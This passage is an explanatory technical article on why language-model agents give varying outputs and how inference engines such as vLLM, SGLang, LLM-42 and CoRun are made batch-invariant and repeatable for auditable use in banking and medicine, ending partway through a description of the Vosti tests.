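# Can autonomous AI in banking, medicine and supply chains be made deterministic and auditable?

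## The claim, and what deterministic and auditable mean

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model selects an action in other software, receives the result and selects the next action. Software companies and consultancies propose such agents for sorting money-laundering alerts in banks, handling paperwork and prescriptions in medicine, and ordering stock in supply chains. In all of these fields, someone may have to explain a single decision to a supervisor, a court or a patient months or years later. Language models make this harder because the same request can produce a different answer the second time.

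A system is deterministic if the same input always gives the same result. It is auditable if an outsider can establish afterwards what it did, on what evidence, under which rule and on whose authority. A system can have either property without the other, although sales material often treats them as one.

### The claim and its opposite

*Why Deterministic Agentic AI Is the Breakthrough Modern Banking Needs*, published in June 2025 by the lending-software company JurisTech, is a typical commercial statement of the claim. It describes a workflow with predefined steps, in which a language model may summarise an applicant's income statements while fixed rules check the credit score, income threshold and debt-to-income ratio. The company concedes that two runs may produce different text, but says that outputs are "consistently aligned with the same rules, logic, and reasoning framework". It also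 bases accountability on being able to "explain and reproduce an AI's actions on demand", which consistent alignment with the same rules does not guarantee.

Deloitte's *Agentic AI in Banking* calls for auditability but not determinism. Its example is a bank team that reviews thousands of money-laundering alerts every working day, which an agent could sort. Deloitte says that "autonomy at scale must remain demonstrably auditable", meaning that the bank must be able to show how the agent reached a decision, which controls constrained it and who was accountable. It advises banks to define the process, the owner and the evidence before building the agent. Both texts advertise what their publishers sell, and neither reports a measurement.

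Other sellers go further. MightyBot's *Why AI agents need deterministic policy enforcement* defines the company's product as one that produces the same output and the same audit trail for the same input, whenever and however often the workflow runs. *From Static Compliance to Living Compliance*, from the law firm Foley & Lardner, describes a division of labour for health care in which the language model interprets a request and a rule-following program carries it out.

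Other vendors take the opposite view. According to AgenticRail's *Deterministic AI Enforcement*, an auditor can check an ordinary program, but not a language model, by reading its code. The company concludes that only the software that approves or blocks the agent's actions is auditable. Predflow's *The Determinism Deficit in Autonomous Finance Agents Preventing Audit Compliance* calls the problem a "fundamental limit of current agentic capabilities". A research paper, *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), argues more generally that unless an outsider can at least approximately regenerate an agent's outputs, no later check in software can tell authorised behaviour from unauthorised.

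### How a language model and an agent work

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next token. Later scores depend on the tokens already chosen, so one different token early on can change the rest of the answer.

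Temperature is a number T that controls how far the choice favours the front-runner. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If the only two tokens are "escalate", with a logit of 2.0, and "close", with 1.5, then "escalate" has a probability of 62% at T = 1, 56% at T = 2 and 73% at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the formula is undefined, and by convention the software always takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. Above zero it draws a token at random, using a generator whose whole sequence of numbers follows from a starting value, the seed. The same seed and the same logits give the same draws, but neither fixing the seed nor setting T to zero keeps the logits the same.

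The providers claim only limited determinism for these controls. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* offers "(mostly) deterministic" outputs to developers who fix the seed and all other settings. It also offers a fingerprint that identifies the server configuration, which OpenAI says may change a few times a year. Microsoft, which resells the same models, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint both match.

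Many newer models no longer let developers set the temperature. Google marks the setting as deprecated and ignores it, and Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* tells developers to remove it from their requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets a temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October. The common advice to "set the temperature to zero" is out of date for many of the models a bank can rent today.

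*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) tested whether commercial models give the same answer when a request is repeated. Suzuki sent 70 requests, each asking whether public documents on blood glucose meters met a regulatory requirement, to fourteen commercial deployments (a deployment is one model reached through one provider's service). Each deployment received every request five times on each of two days. Eight deployments rejected temperature zero, and four accepted the setting but ignored it. All fourteen gave differing answers to at least one request, and in twelve the label changed, for instance from "Satisfied" to "Not satisfied". Even Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran at temperature zero, changed its label on 4 of the 70 requests through Anthropic's own service. The work is a preprint by a single author whose company built a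 competing deterministic system, and nobody outside that company has yet reproduced the system's results.

Suzuki's models answered one request at a time, whereas an agent calls a model repeatedly in a loop. Suppose a bank's monitoring rule flags a transfer of €9,500 from a bakery's account to a trading company abroad. The agent has to triage the alert by closing it as harmless or escalating it to a human investigator. A program sends the model its instructions, the alert and a list of tools. The model responds with a tool call, in this case a request to fetch the customer's file, with the account number as its argument. The program runs the lookup, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. The next three tool calls fetch a year of past transfers, check the recipient against the sanctions lists and search the bank's written policy. The fifth closes the alert and gives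 a short reason.

The ordered list of those five calls is the run's path. A path can be defined with or without the calls' arguments and results. The choice matters because two runs can both check the sanctions list but spell the recipient's name differently.

### Where variation enters

If the bank runs the agent again on the bakery's alert, the second run can depart from the first for any of these reasons:

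- Random sampling: above temperature zero the software draws each token, so "escalate" can come up where "close" did before.
- Server arithmetic: a server handles many requests together, and rounding can shift the logits slightly depending on how it groups them.
- Hardware and software versions: a move to another model of graphics processor changed 34 of 776 labels in the system that Suzuki built to be deterministic.
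- Changes of model: providers withdraw models, as Anthropic did when it gave two months' notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2026.
- Order of retrieved documents: the policy search can return its passages in another order, or return other passages.
- Live data: sanctions lists, balances and customer files change between one run and the next.
- Timing of tool calls: when an agent sends several calls at once, the results can arrive in a different order, or one can fail to arrive.

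Few people suspect that document search can return different results for the same query. *ContextNest* (2026) reports a test in which 50 queries were each run 20 times on a collection of 1,060 synthetic documents. A widely used method, which compares numerical representations of meaning through an approximate index, returned varying sets of documents for 80% of the queries. On average, two runs of the same query shared 61% of their results. Plain keyword search returned the same documents every time. Suzuki's system also searched by meaning, but it scored every passage exactly, and its results did not vary. The variation is therefore more likely to come from the approximate index than from searching by meaning, and a bank can avoid using such an index.

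A change of model is harder to avoid. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, gave 32 invented financial cases to four successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus over 185 days. The most frequent verdict on each case stayed the same through the second release. Under the third and fourth releases, it matched the original in only about 91% of cases, and every changed verdict was more cautious. The cases that changed under the third release were not the ones that changed under the fourth, so the steady overall rate could not be used to identify which past decisions needed review.

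A bank that hosts its own model can keep the sampling, arithmetic and versions fixed, but the sanctions list will still change. A triage agent would be useless if it gave the same answer after a payment's recipient was added to the list.

### What counts as the same

Whether two runs agree depends on what one compares.

| Level | Two runs agree when | In the bakery's case |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | every score is identical to the last bit | "close" gets exactly the same score twice |
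| Text | the outputs match character for character | the two case notes have the same wording |
| Decision | the chosen category matches | both runs close the alert |
| Path | the same tool calls occur in the same order | both runs check sanctions before policy |
| Outcome | the same thing happens in the world | the transfer goes through both times |

Identical logits, with the same rule for choosing tokens, give identical text, and identical text contains the same decision. Neither implication holds in reverse. Two runs can close the same alert for different reasons, or one can close it without checking the sanctions list. Two runs can also both escalate the alert but have different outcomes, if in one of them the money had already left.

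The measured gaps between levels are large. On the first day of Suzuki's test, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its label on 11 of the 70 requests, the passages it cited on 23 and its full text on all 70. Gemini 3.8 Flash, through Google's developer service, kept every label the same that day, but its text varied on 14 requests. Han found a similar pattern when a small open model played ten agents that passed reports down a chain. The recorded text differed between repetitions in all 32 cases, and the verdict differed in 25. A seller who reports only that decisions are stable leaves out whether the text an auditor reads is stable too.

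The number of repetitions also matters, because a system that gives its usual answer only 55% of the time still has a 5% chance of giving that answer in all five runs of a test (0.55 to the fifth power).

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) calls identical outputs "the wrong starting point" for controlling a process. It proposes that an organisation decide beforehand which properties of a result the next step uses, and treat two results as equivalent if they match on those properties. For the alert, these might be the decision, the policy clause and the documents cited, while the wording could vary. A fixed check then determines whether a result may take effect. The proposal is a design worked out for software development, and the paper does not test it in an experiment. One problem for a bank is that a check can accept more than one result. If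 it would accept both "close" and "escalate" for the bakery, two customers with the same facts could be treated differently even though both decisions were properly approved.

### What an audit asks for

An auditor who opens the bakery's file six months later needs a complete record of everything the agent received, every call it made and every result that came back. The auditor also needs the evidence behind the decision, to judge whether the past transfers explain this one. To check conformance, the auditor must be able to tell whether closing the alert followed the policy in force that day. Finally, someone who had the authority to let the agent close alerts must answer for the closing of this one.

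Practitioners ask for much the same. Madalin Stefirca, chief technology officer of the software firm Maxcode, told The Paypers that a log should record, at the moment of the decision, what data the agent received, what it concluded and what it triggered. He said legal responsibility stays with the institution and usually with a named individual inside it. In medicine, Wolters Kluwer (2026) emphasizes that a clinician should be able to trace a recommendation back to its source evidence.

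How much evidence an auditor needs depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Han distinguishes agents that assist, recommend, act with approval and act alone. Han also defines a "verifiability gap" as the verification a decision requires minus the verification the surviving evidence allows, or zero if the evidence suffices. A bank can close the gap by keeping more evidence or giving the agent less authority.

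Repetition can help meet the four requirements, though it is not one of them. Suzuki argues that if a rerun on the stored inputs gives the same bytes, this shows that the recorded configuration still produces the recorded result, and after any change the bank can list exactly which results changed. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents a safety analysis tool that does not rely on repetition, because providers do not guarantee identical answers. The tool instead stores a hash of each prompt and response, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the text. The hashes can prove that a surviving text is the original, but they cannot be used to recover a text that nobody kept.

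The stronger thesis of *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, that verification is impossible without regeneration, is overstated. An auditor with a trustworthy log and a list of permissions can check, without rerunning anything, whether the agent was allowed to close an alert of a given size. A rerun helps the auditor check whether the log itself is true.

The difference between determinism and auditability is clearest in a system that repeats a mistake. Suppose the bank has removed every source of variation, but its instructions to the agent contain last year's list of high-risk countries, and the recipient's country was added in January. The agent closes the bakery's alert, and a thousand reruns produce exactly the same output. Every one of those decisions breaks the bank's policy, and comparing the runs will not reveal the error. Han's experiments show a milder version of this problem. A single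 agent cleared some of eight money-laundering cases and escalated others, while a network of forty escalated all eight. Across all 32 cases, runs agreed more with forty agents than with five, partly because the system had largely stopped distinguishing between cases.

A human analyst given the same alert reads the file, notes which transfers and which policy clause she relied on, closes the alert and signs. A colleague countersigns. An auditor can follow every step, but nobody could rerun the analyst's work and guarantee the same note. Conventional compliance works this way, and Cognizant's *When AI agents act on your behalf, who manages the risk?* (2026) describes it as assuming that human decisions can be explained and attributed to individuals. Even Predflow, which writes of a determinism deficit, asks only that an agent be as easy to audit as a member of staff. Unlike the agent, though,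 the analyst can answer the auditor's questions under her own name and lose her job over her answers.

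## Why identical requests get different answers

A bank can host its own model, keep the software version fixed and set the temperature to zero, and still get two different case notes for the bakery's alert. The remaining cause is the server's arithmetic. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives the fullest account of it. The lab's researchers measured the variation in one large model, explained where it came from and removed it.

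### A thousand identical requests

The model was Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens for each answer. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's birthplace. At token 103, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 answers account for at most 8 of the 80 different texts, so at least 72 came from later differences among the answers that named Queens. Both versions of the birthplace are correct, so the first difference affected only the wording.

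The researchers then replaced some of the kernels, the small programs that do the model's arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU). They kept the same model, prompt and temperature, and this time all 1,000 answers were identical.

### How rounding depends on the order of addition

Computers store a language model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits whatever the number's size. A computer that keeps three decimal digits can store 1000, as 1.00 × 10³, but the next number it can store is 1010, and it rounds anything in between to the nearer of the two. Now suppose this computer has to add 1000 and four 4s. The exact answer is 1016.

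| Order of addition | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From left to right | 1000 + 4 = 1004, which rounds to 1000; the same happens with each of the other fours | 1000 |
| The fours first | 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16; 1000 + 16 = 1016, which rounds to 1020 | 1020 |
| In two groups | 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000; 4 + 4 + 4 = 12; 1000 + 12 = 1012, which rounds to 1010 | 1010 |

The computer followed its rounding rule correctly in all three cases. Suppose the sum is the logit of "close" in the bakery's case, and "escalate" has a logit of 1010. Adding from left to right gives "close" 1000, so the agent escalates the alert. Adding the fours first gives "close" 1020, so the agent closes the alert. In the third order, the two tokens tie. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't prevent this, because the rounding has already changed which token scores highest.

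Real logits are much smaller than these numbers, and the computer rounds them in binary. Many models run in BF16, a format that uses 16 bits per number and keeps fewer than three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the same pattern as the one above, adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. If the two small numbers are added first, the total of 1.0043 rounds up to about 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the sum rounds back to 1, and it does so again after 0.0027 is added. In FP32, which uses 32 bits, both orders give the same result here. Other sums still depend on the order in FP32, but the results differ only in a much later digit.

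A shift in the last digit changes the text only when two tokens have almost the same score. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, two runs produced the same text until the next word could be either "know" or "have". In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. By the formula that converts logits to probabilities, the two logits in the first run were about 0.125 apart. BF16 numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so a logit in that range has to move only two steps to close the gap.

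How often this happens depends on the model and the number format. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared 32,640 next-token choices by a very small Qwen model, made once with the text alone on the GPU and once alongside 31 other texts. Sixty-two choices (0.19%) changed, and in each case the two leading logits had been less than 0.05 apart. In a separate comparison of number formats, over the same number of choices, 320 changed in BF16, 45 in FP16 (a more precise 16-bit format), and none in FP32.

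Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, measured five larger models in BF16 and found that between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens changed. In four of the models, the replacement was always one of the three highest-scoring tokens, as expected if near-ties were the cause. The fifth, a model trained to reason at length, fits that explanation less well, because about a tenth of its replacements came from outside the 50 highest-scoring tokens.

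### Why the order changes between runs

The usual explanation for the changing order is that a GPU has many cores working at once. If each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, an operation called an atomic add, the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs used in most of these experiments, confirms that such sums can differ slightly from run to run. Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation in language models partly to the order in which parallel threads execute. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog entry also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, wrote that he, like many others, had believed this explanation until he read the lab's post.

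A language model's forward pass turns the text so far into logits for the next token. Thinking Machines Lab argues that variation in the order in which GPU cores finish mostly does not explain differences in the forward pass's results. In one short program, a GPU multiplies the same two 2,048-by-2,048 matrices 1,000 times. Every result is identical to the last bit, even though the cores work in parallel and the numbers are in BF16. The results match because this multiplication, like the rest of a typical forward pass, uses no atomic adds, which let cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Instead, either each core adds up a separate list of numbers, or the software combines the cores' partial sums in a fixed order. The lab names only one common language-model operation that still gains much from atomic adds, and it is used in training.

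Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty provide independent support. Before testing each text alongside others, they ran it twice alone, and no token changed in any valid run. However, *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) lists thread timing as a cause of variation in one kind of matrix multiplication. Software that combines partial sums as they arrive would produce varying results, so the usual explanation can hold for particular kernels. NVIDIA's own library for sums uses a fixed order by default.

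The number of requests the server processes together does change from one run to the next. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, because this keeps the GPU's cores busy. At night the bakery's alert may be alone in its batch, and on Monday morning it may share the batch with 31 others. The batch size determines the shape of the matrices the GPU multiplies. The software divides the additions among the cores differently for different shapes, so the partial sums combine in a different order.

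The lab demonstrates the effect by multiplying the first row of a matrix by a second matrix, then multiplying all 2,048 rows and comparing the first row of that result with the earlier one. The two would be identical in exact arithmetic, but on the GPU they differed by as much as 1,669. The difference is unusually large because the inputs range from −1,000 to 1,000, so the sums contain terms of up to a million. Each calculation still gives exactly the same result when repeated.

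Whether such a server is deterministic therefore depends on what counts as its input. If the input is everything all customers sent at that moment, the server always gives the same result. But a bank that rents a model sees only its own request and cannot reproduce the rest. For the bank, the server is not deterministic because it lacks batch invariance, the property that a request's result does not depend on which or how many other requests share its batch. The text of other customers' requests does not leak into the answer. According to the lab, servers running on ordinary processors or Google's specialised ones have the same problem.

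The number of possible orders is limited. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got exactly the same pattern of deviations with batches of 16, 32 and 64, which suggests that the software divided the work the same way for all three. The limited number of orders may partly explain why the 1,000 requests about Feynman produced 80 different answers rather than several hundred.

The same experiments also show how a test can miss the problem. With texts of 512 tokens, the small model's results did not depend on the batch size. With 384 tokens, they were unaffected in batches of 32, but more than half of the steps showed some deviation in batches of 8 and 16. A bank that tested a server with documents of only one length could conclude that identical requests always get identical results, and then find that they do not for slightly shorter documents.

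### The three operations that the lab rewrote

Most steps of the forward pass process each number separately, so batch size doesn't affect their results. The exceptions are RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention, which add up long lists of numbers. To make these operations batch-invariant, the lab had to keep the order of additions for each request the same at every batch size.

RMSNorm is the simplest. Inside the model a list of numbers represents each token, and RMSNorm rescales the list to a standard size. For a list x₁ to xₙ, with weights w that the model learned in training, it computes

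yᵢ = wᵢ · xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + xₙ²) / n)

The result of the sum of squares depends on the order of addition. A large batch has at least one list for every core, and a single core adds up each list. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so a programmer who cares about speed splits each list among several cores and adds their partial sums at the end, which changes the order. The lab's simplest remedy is never to split a list and to leave the spare cores idle. It considers the slowdown acceptable because small batches finish quickly anyway. The alternative is to split every list the same way at every batch size, which wastes some work on large batches.

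Matrix multiplication has two weak points. Every number in the result is a sum of products,

cᵢⱼ = aᵢ₁b₁ⱼ + aᵢ₂b₂ⱼ + … + aᵢₖbₖⱼ

and the GPU normally divides the result into square tiles and gives each tile to one core, which computes the whole of every sum in it. With tiles of 128 by 128, a result of 1,024 by 1,024 has only 64 tiles, too few to occupy the GPU. Software then splits the sums themselves among several cores, a method called split-K. *LLM-42* (2026), which describes a later system for repeatable answers, also gives split-K as an example of how the order of addition can change. The other weak point is the GPU's built-in instructions for multiplying small blocks of numbers. These come in several sizes, which may add in different orders internally, and the fastest size depends on the batch. The lab's remedy for both is to choose one tile size and one instruction and use them for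 every shape. Its version ran about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library, with heavier losses at very small batch sizes.

Attention, which lets the model use earlier tokens when it computes the next one, is the hardest of the three operations to fix. For each earlier token, the server stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The model compares the current token with each key, then adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match well. This sum covers all the preceding text, and the order of addition can change for two reasons.

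One reason is the way servers store text they have already processed. Some kernels add up the stored keys and values separately from the new ones. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens stored and 48 new. The stored tokens take three blocks, the last only partly full, and the new tokens take two more. Processing all 128 tokens together would take four blocks instead of five and group the additions differently. The lab's remedy is to write the new keys and values into storage before attention begins, so that the layout is always the same. Agents are particularly exposed to this problem because each call to the model repeats the conversation so far, which the server may or may not still have stored.

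The other reason is also a shortage of parallel work. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and processing a single new token against a long stored text would keep only a few GPU cores busy. The usual kernel therefore splits the stored text into as many parts as it needs to occupy the GPU. It might split a text of 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250 when the server is quiet and two parts of 500 when it is busy. The lab instead fixes the size of the parts and lets their number vary with the length of the text. With a size of 256, a 1,000-token text always has three parts of 256 tokens and one of 232, whatever else the server is doing.

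### What the fix costs and where it stops working

The lab measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU. The standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42, about 62% longer than the standard software. The researchers had not optimised their kernels much, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an overhead of about 34% later the same month. The lab gives no timing for the 235-billion-parameter model that produced the 80 answers, and the code it released with the post lacked the fixed-size parts for attention.

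The 1,000 identical answers came from one model, one prompt and one configuration of hardware and software. The lab points out that a calculation that repeats exactly on one GPU may give a different result on another GPU or under another software version. PyTorch, the software library that the lab's code builds on, does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms. NVIDIA offers only a partial solution. Its library can compute sums that match on different GPUs, but large sums then take 20% to 30% longer, and a model's forward pass involves much more than sums.

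Yuan and colleagues measured how much these other differences can matter when uncontrolled. They ran the same mathematics problems in twelve configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For one reasoning model in BF16, the answers to more than 90% of the problems were not identical across all configurations. Using FP32 reduced this to 2.2% but doubled the memory and time needed. Batch-invariant kernels like the lab's remove only the effect of batch size. The number of GPUs matters because a model too large for one GPU must be divided among several, which then add up their partial results. The lab left these additions out of its discussion.

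The type of GPU may be the hardest of these for a bank to keep constant. Even Suzuki's deterministic system gave some different labels on another type. To rerun a decision five years later, a bank would have to keep the old model, the old software and the old type of GPU in working order.

### How one token changes an agent's run

The Feynman experiment also involved no tools. The 1,000 requests contained identical text, and each exchange ended after one answer. An agent's later requests include its earlier answers and its tools' results, so if an early answer differs between runs, the next request differs too.

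Two runs of the same request perform almost the same computation until the first token that differs. Chu and colleagues compared the stored keys and values of a request processed in a batch with those of a reference run free of batch effects. The rounding differences stayed small and roughly constant from token to token. At the first changed token, where the model starts continuing a different text, they jumped by a factor of 41 for the keys and 44 for the values in the last layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

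*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) shows how a small difference between runs can change an agent's result. The study had agents repair faults in published software, running every agent ten times on 500 tasks. In one task, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature zero wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning about how to change a part of the web framework Django. At token 94, one run went on to "search for" the relevant code and the other to "check" the source. The first run then looked inside a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed the task. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

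The experiment was not designed to separate the effect of batch size from other causes, but here the two runs split before either had called a tool, so no tool result can have caused the split. Splitting this early was not unusual. When two runs of this model differed, the median first difference was at token 32 at temperature zero and token 9 with random sampling. Temperature zero only delayed the split, and the share of tasks the model solved still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% over ten repetitions with the same tools.

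In the bakery's case, a changed token could turn the agent's search of the bank's policy from "payments to new suppliers" into "payments abroad". The search would return different passages, and the agent would decide on different evidence. This is more likely in longer runs. On one set of mathematics problems, Chu and colleagues found that 0.48% of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's tokens changed. If every token independently had that chance of changing, a 200-token passage would have a 38% chance of staying the same. An agent that wrote 200 tokens before each of its five tool calls would have less than a 1% chance of producing the same text throughout. The calculation is rough because the risk is concentrated in near-ties. Many of the changes would also affect only the wording of a note.

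Batch-invariant kernels would prevent these splits as long as every request in the second run matched its counterpart in the first. Tool results can make the requests differ even without rounding. If the sanctions service includes the time of day in its reply, the agent's next request will differ by a few digits between runs, and even exact arithmetic won't guarantee that the agent writes the same thing.

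## Inference software built to repeat itself exactly

Thinking Machines Lab released its batch-invariant kernels as research code. To use them, a bank or hospital needs them built into an inference engine, the server program that loads a model onto GPUs, groups incoming requests and returns the answers. Two widely used open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang, now include such kernels, and whoever runs the engine can switch them on. A hospital can do this only if it runs an open model on its own machines, because the provider runs the engine for a rented model.

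### What an operator can switch on

Operators turn on vLLM's batch-invariant mode by setting one variable before starting the server. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a model's output then no longer depends on the size of the batch or the order of the requests in it. The mode runs on NVIDIA GPUs of compute capability 8.0 or higher, three families of AMD Instinct processors, and Intel GPUs. The project still labels it beta and lists the models it has tested, including DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. It also warns that the mode may fail for some models divided among several GPUs. If the data the GPUs add together is not a multiple of 16 bytes, the engine may switch between two methods of addition as the batch size changes. None of the listed models has this problem, but a bank that uses another model would have to check.

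SGLang's deterministic mode also takes one setting at launch. Neither engine requires a temperature of zero. An ordinary engine's random draws can depend on the batch, so SGLang computes each request's randomness from that request's own seed. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists three compatible sets of attention kernels: FlashInfer, FlashAttention 3 and Triton. With FlashInfer, the operator has to give up the cache that lets a request reuse stored keys and values from an earlier request with the same opening text. This loss matters for agents because they resend the whole conversation with every call.

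SGLang's developers also had to change how the engine divides long prompts. Suppose two prompts of 6,000 tokens arrive together and the engine processes up to 8,192 tokens at a time. It would normally take all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. If the attention kernel sums in blocks of 2,048 tokens, this cut falls 144 tokens into the second prompt's second block, and it would fall somewhere else if the first prompt were shorter. In deterministic mode, the engine cuts only at multiples of the block size.

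When LMSYS introduced the deterministic mode, it ran several tests of 50 trials each on the model Qwen3-8B. The mode produced only one distinct output in every test, while the ordinary software produced 18 in one of them. LMSYS still recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because it was much slower.

### Checking the tokens afterwards

The slowdown is worst on a server that handles mixed traffic. *LLM-42*, a paper from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington published in January 2026, reports a test in which the SGLang engine produced 845 tokens per second while handling ten ordinary requests at once, and 931 with an eleventh. When the eleventh request required a repeatable answer, the engine had to run all eleven through the batch-invariant kernels, and throughput fell by 56% to about 415 tokens per second. If a bank ran its alert triage and its staff chatbot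 on the same server, a single alert that required a repeatable answer could slow down the chatbot for all staff using it.

The system that the paper proposes, also called LLM-42, lets the operator request determinism for individual requests. It relies on the fact that, with most kernels, a calculation with a fixed shape always comes out the same. For a request that needs a repeatable answer, the engine works as follows:

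1. It processes the prompt without mixing in whatever other prompts have arrived, so the first token of the answer is repeatable.
2. It writes the next tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, in a batch with any other requests.
3. After a set number of tokens, for instance 64, it feeds them back through the same model in one pass whose shape never varies.
4. It compares the two results. If they agree, it releases the tokens to the user. At the first disagreement it keeps the tokens before that point, inserts the token from the fixed-shape pass and discards the rest.
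5. It replaces the stored keys and values from the fast run with those from the fixed-shape pass, and continues writing.

In the bakery's case, the fast run might write "The payment is consistent with past orders", while the fixed-shape pass chooses "matches" after "The payment". The engine would then keep "The payment matches", discard the fast run's other words before the user sees them, and write the rest again.

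Checking many tokens at once is more efficient per token, but a disagreement then wastes more work. The engine had to rewrite 6.8% of its tokens when it checked 32 at a time and 46% when it checked 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches from several requests together, such as 32 tokens from each of eight.

When one request in eleven was marked as deterministic, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, about 2% less than the ordinary software. When every request required a repeatable answer, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other. These figures come from Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model. The prototype cannot reuse stored text between the turns of a conversation, so it would have to process everything from the beginning again on each of the five tool calls in the bakery's case.

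### Fixing the shape beforehand

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (August 2026), in *CORUN*, tested LLM-42 on other models and found it slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode when every request required determinism. This may be because LLM-42 discarded many of the tokens it wrote. With 64 tokens per check, it discarded 18% with Qwen3-8B and 45% with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a small rounding difference can change the router's choice, after which the two runs perform different calculations. Many of the largest open models are built this way, so LLM-42's results on a small Llama model may not apply to them. Zhao and colleagues, who work at Nanjing University and Tencent, were comparing LLM-42 with their own system, CoRun.

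CoRun keeps the fast kernels and controls the shape of the batch from the start. For each request, an engine first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then writes the answer one token at a time (decode). CoRun runs each prefill alone, so no other prompt can affect it. During decode, it always gives the GPU a batch of the same size, 256 in the experiments, and fills the empty places with dummy tokens. It would add 224 dummies on Monday morning, when the bakery's alert shares the engine with 31 other requests, and 255 at night, when the alert is alone.

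A fixed shape is enough only if a request's result does not depend on its place in the batch, a property called position invariance. Most standard kernels have this property. To handle two operations that lack it, CoRun stops the attention kernel from splitting the stored text during decode and adds up results from several GPUs in a fixed order. It also ties the random numbers to the request rather than to its place in the batch.

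On three large models, CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. One decode step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with the ordinary software, 88.4 in the batch-invariant mode and 32.6 with CoRun. But the dummy tokens take time to process, so with a single active request, CoRun became slower than the batch-invariant mode once it had more than 64 places to fill. The system therefore suits a bank that sorts thousands of alerts overnight better than a hospital ward that sends a query every few minutes. Zhao and colleagues concede that LLM-42 can match or beat CoRun on a server where only a few requests need repeatable answers.

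The evidence that CoRun's answers repeat is weaker than the evidence for its speed. The researchers ran 32 prompts on each model, once alone and once in a batch of 32, and generated at most eight tokens per prompt. CoRun passed on every prompt, but at the rate of token changes that Chu and colleagues measured in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, an ordinary engine would produce 256 tokens without a change about 29% of the time. The test was stricter than this figure suggests, because it also required the probability of each chosen token to match exactly. But eight tokens are far fewer than an agent writes when it triages an alert.

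### Vosti's definition and the mismatches it exposed

Besides varying the batch, an engine may divide a long prompt into chunks, reuse stored text from an earlier request, or discard that text when memory runs short and compute it again. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, September 2026) defines inference as deterministic only if none of this affects the result.

Let view(r, T) be the list of results that request r receives during a run T of the engine. Each entry in the list consists of all the logits for one position and the token chosen there. Take any two runs, T₁ and T₂, with the same model, software and hardware settings, and any two requests, r₁ and r₂, with the same prompt and the same starting state for the random draws. The engine is deterministic if it is always true that

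view(r₁, T₁) ≼ view(r₂, T₂) or view(r₂, T₂) ≼ view(r₁, T₁)

where a ≼ b means that list a is identical to the beginning of list b. In other words, the two answers must agree at every position, down to the last bit of every logit, for as long as both continue. An engine that always returned zeros would satisfy the definition, as Qin and colleagues point out.

The researchers, who are at Duke University, tested the deterministic modes of vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19 on one NVIDIA H200 GPU. They compared complete sets of logits under four kinds of variation:

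- Batch: the same prompt alone and in batches of two, four and eight.
- Chunks: a long prompt processed in one piece and in pieces of 64 to 1,024 tokens.
- Writing and reading: a response that the engine wrote token by token, and the same response given to a second engine as finished text.
- Reuse: a prompt processed from scratch and one whose opening was already in the cache.

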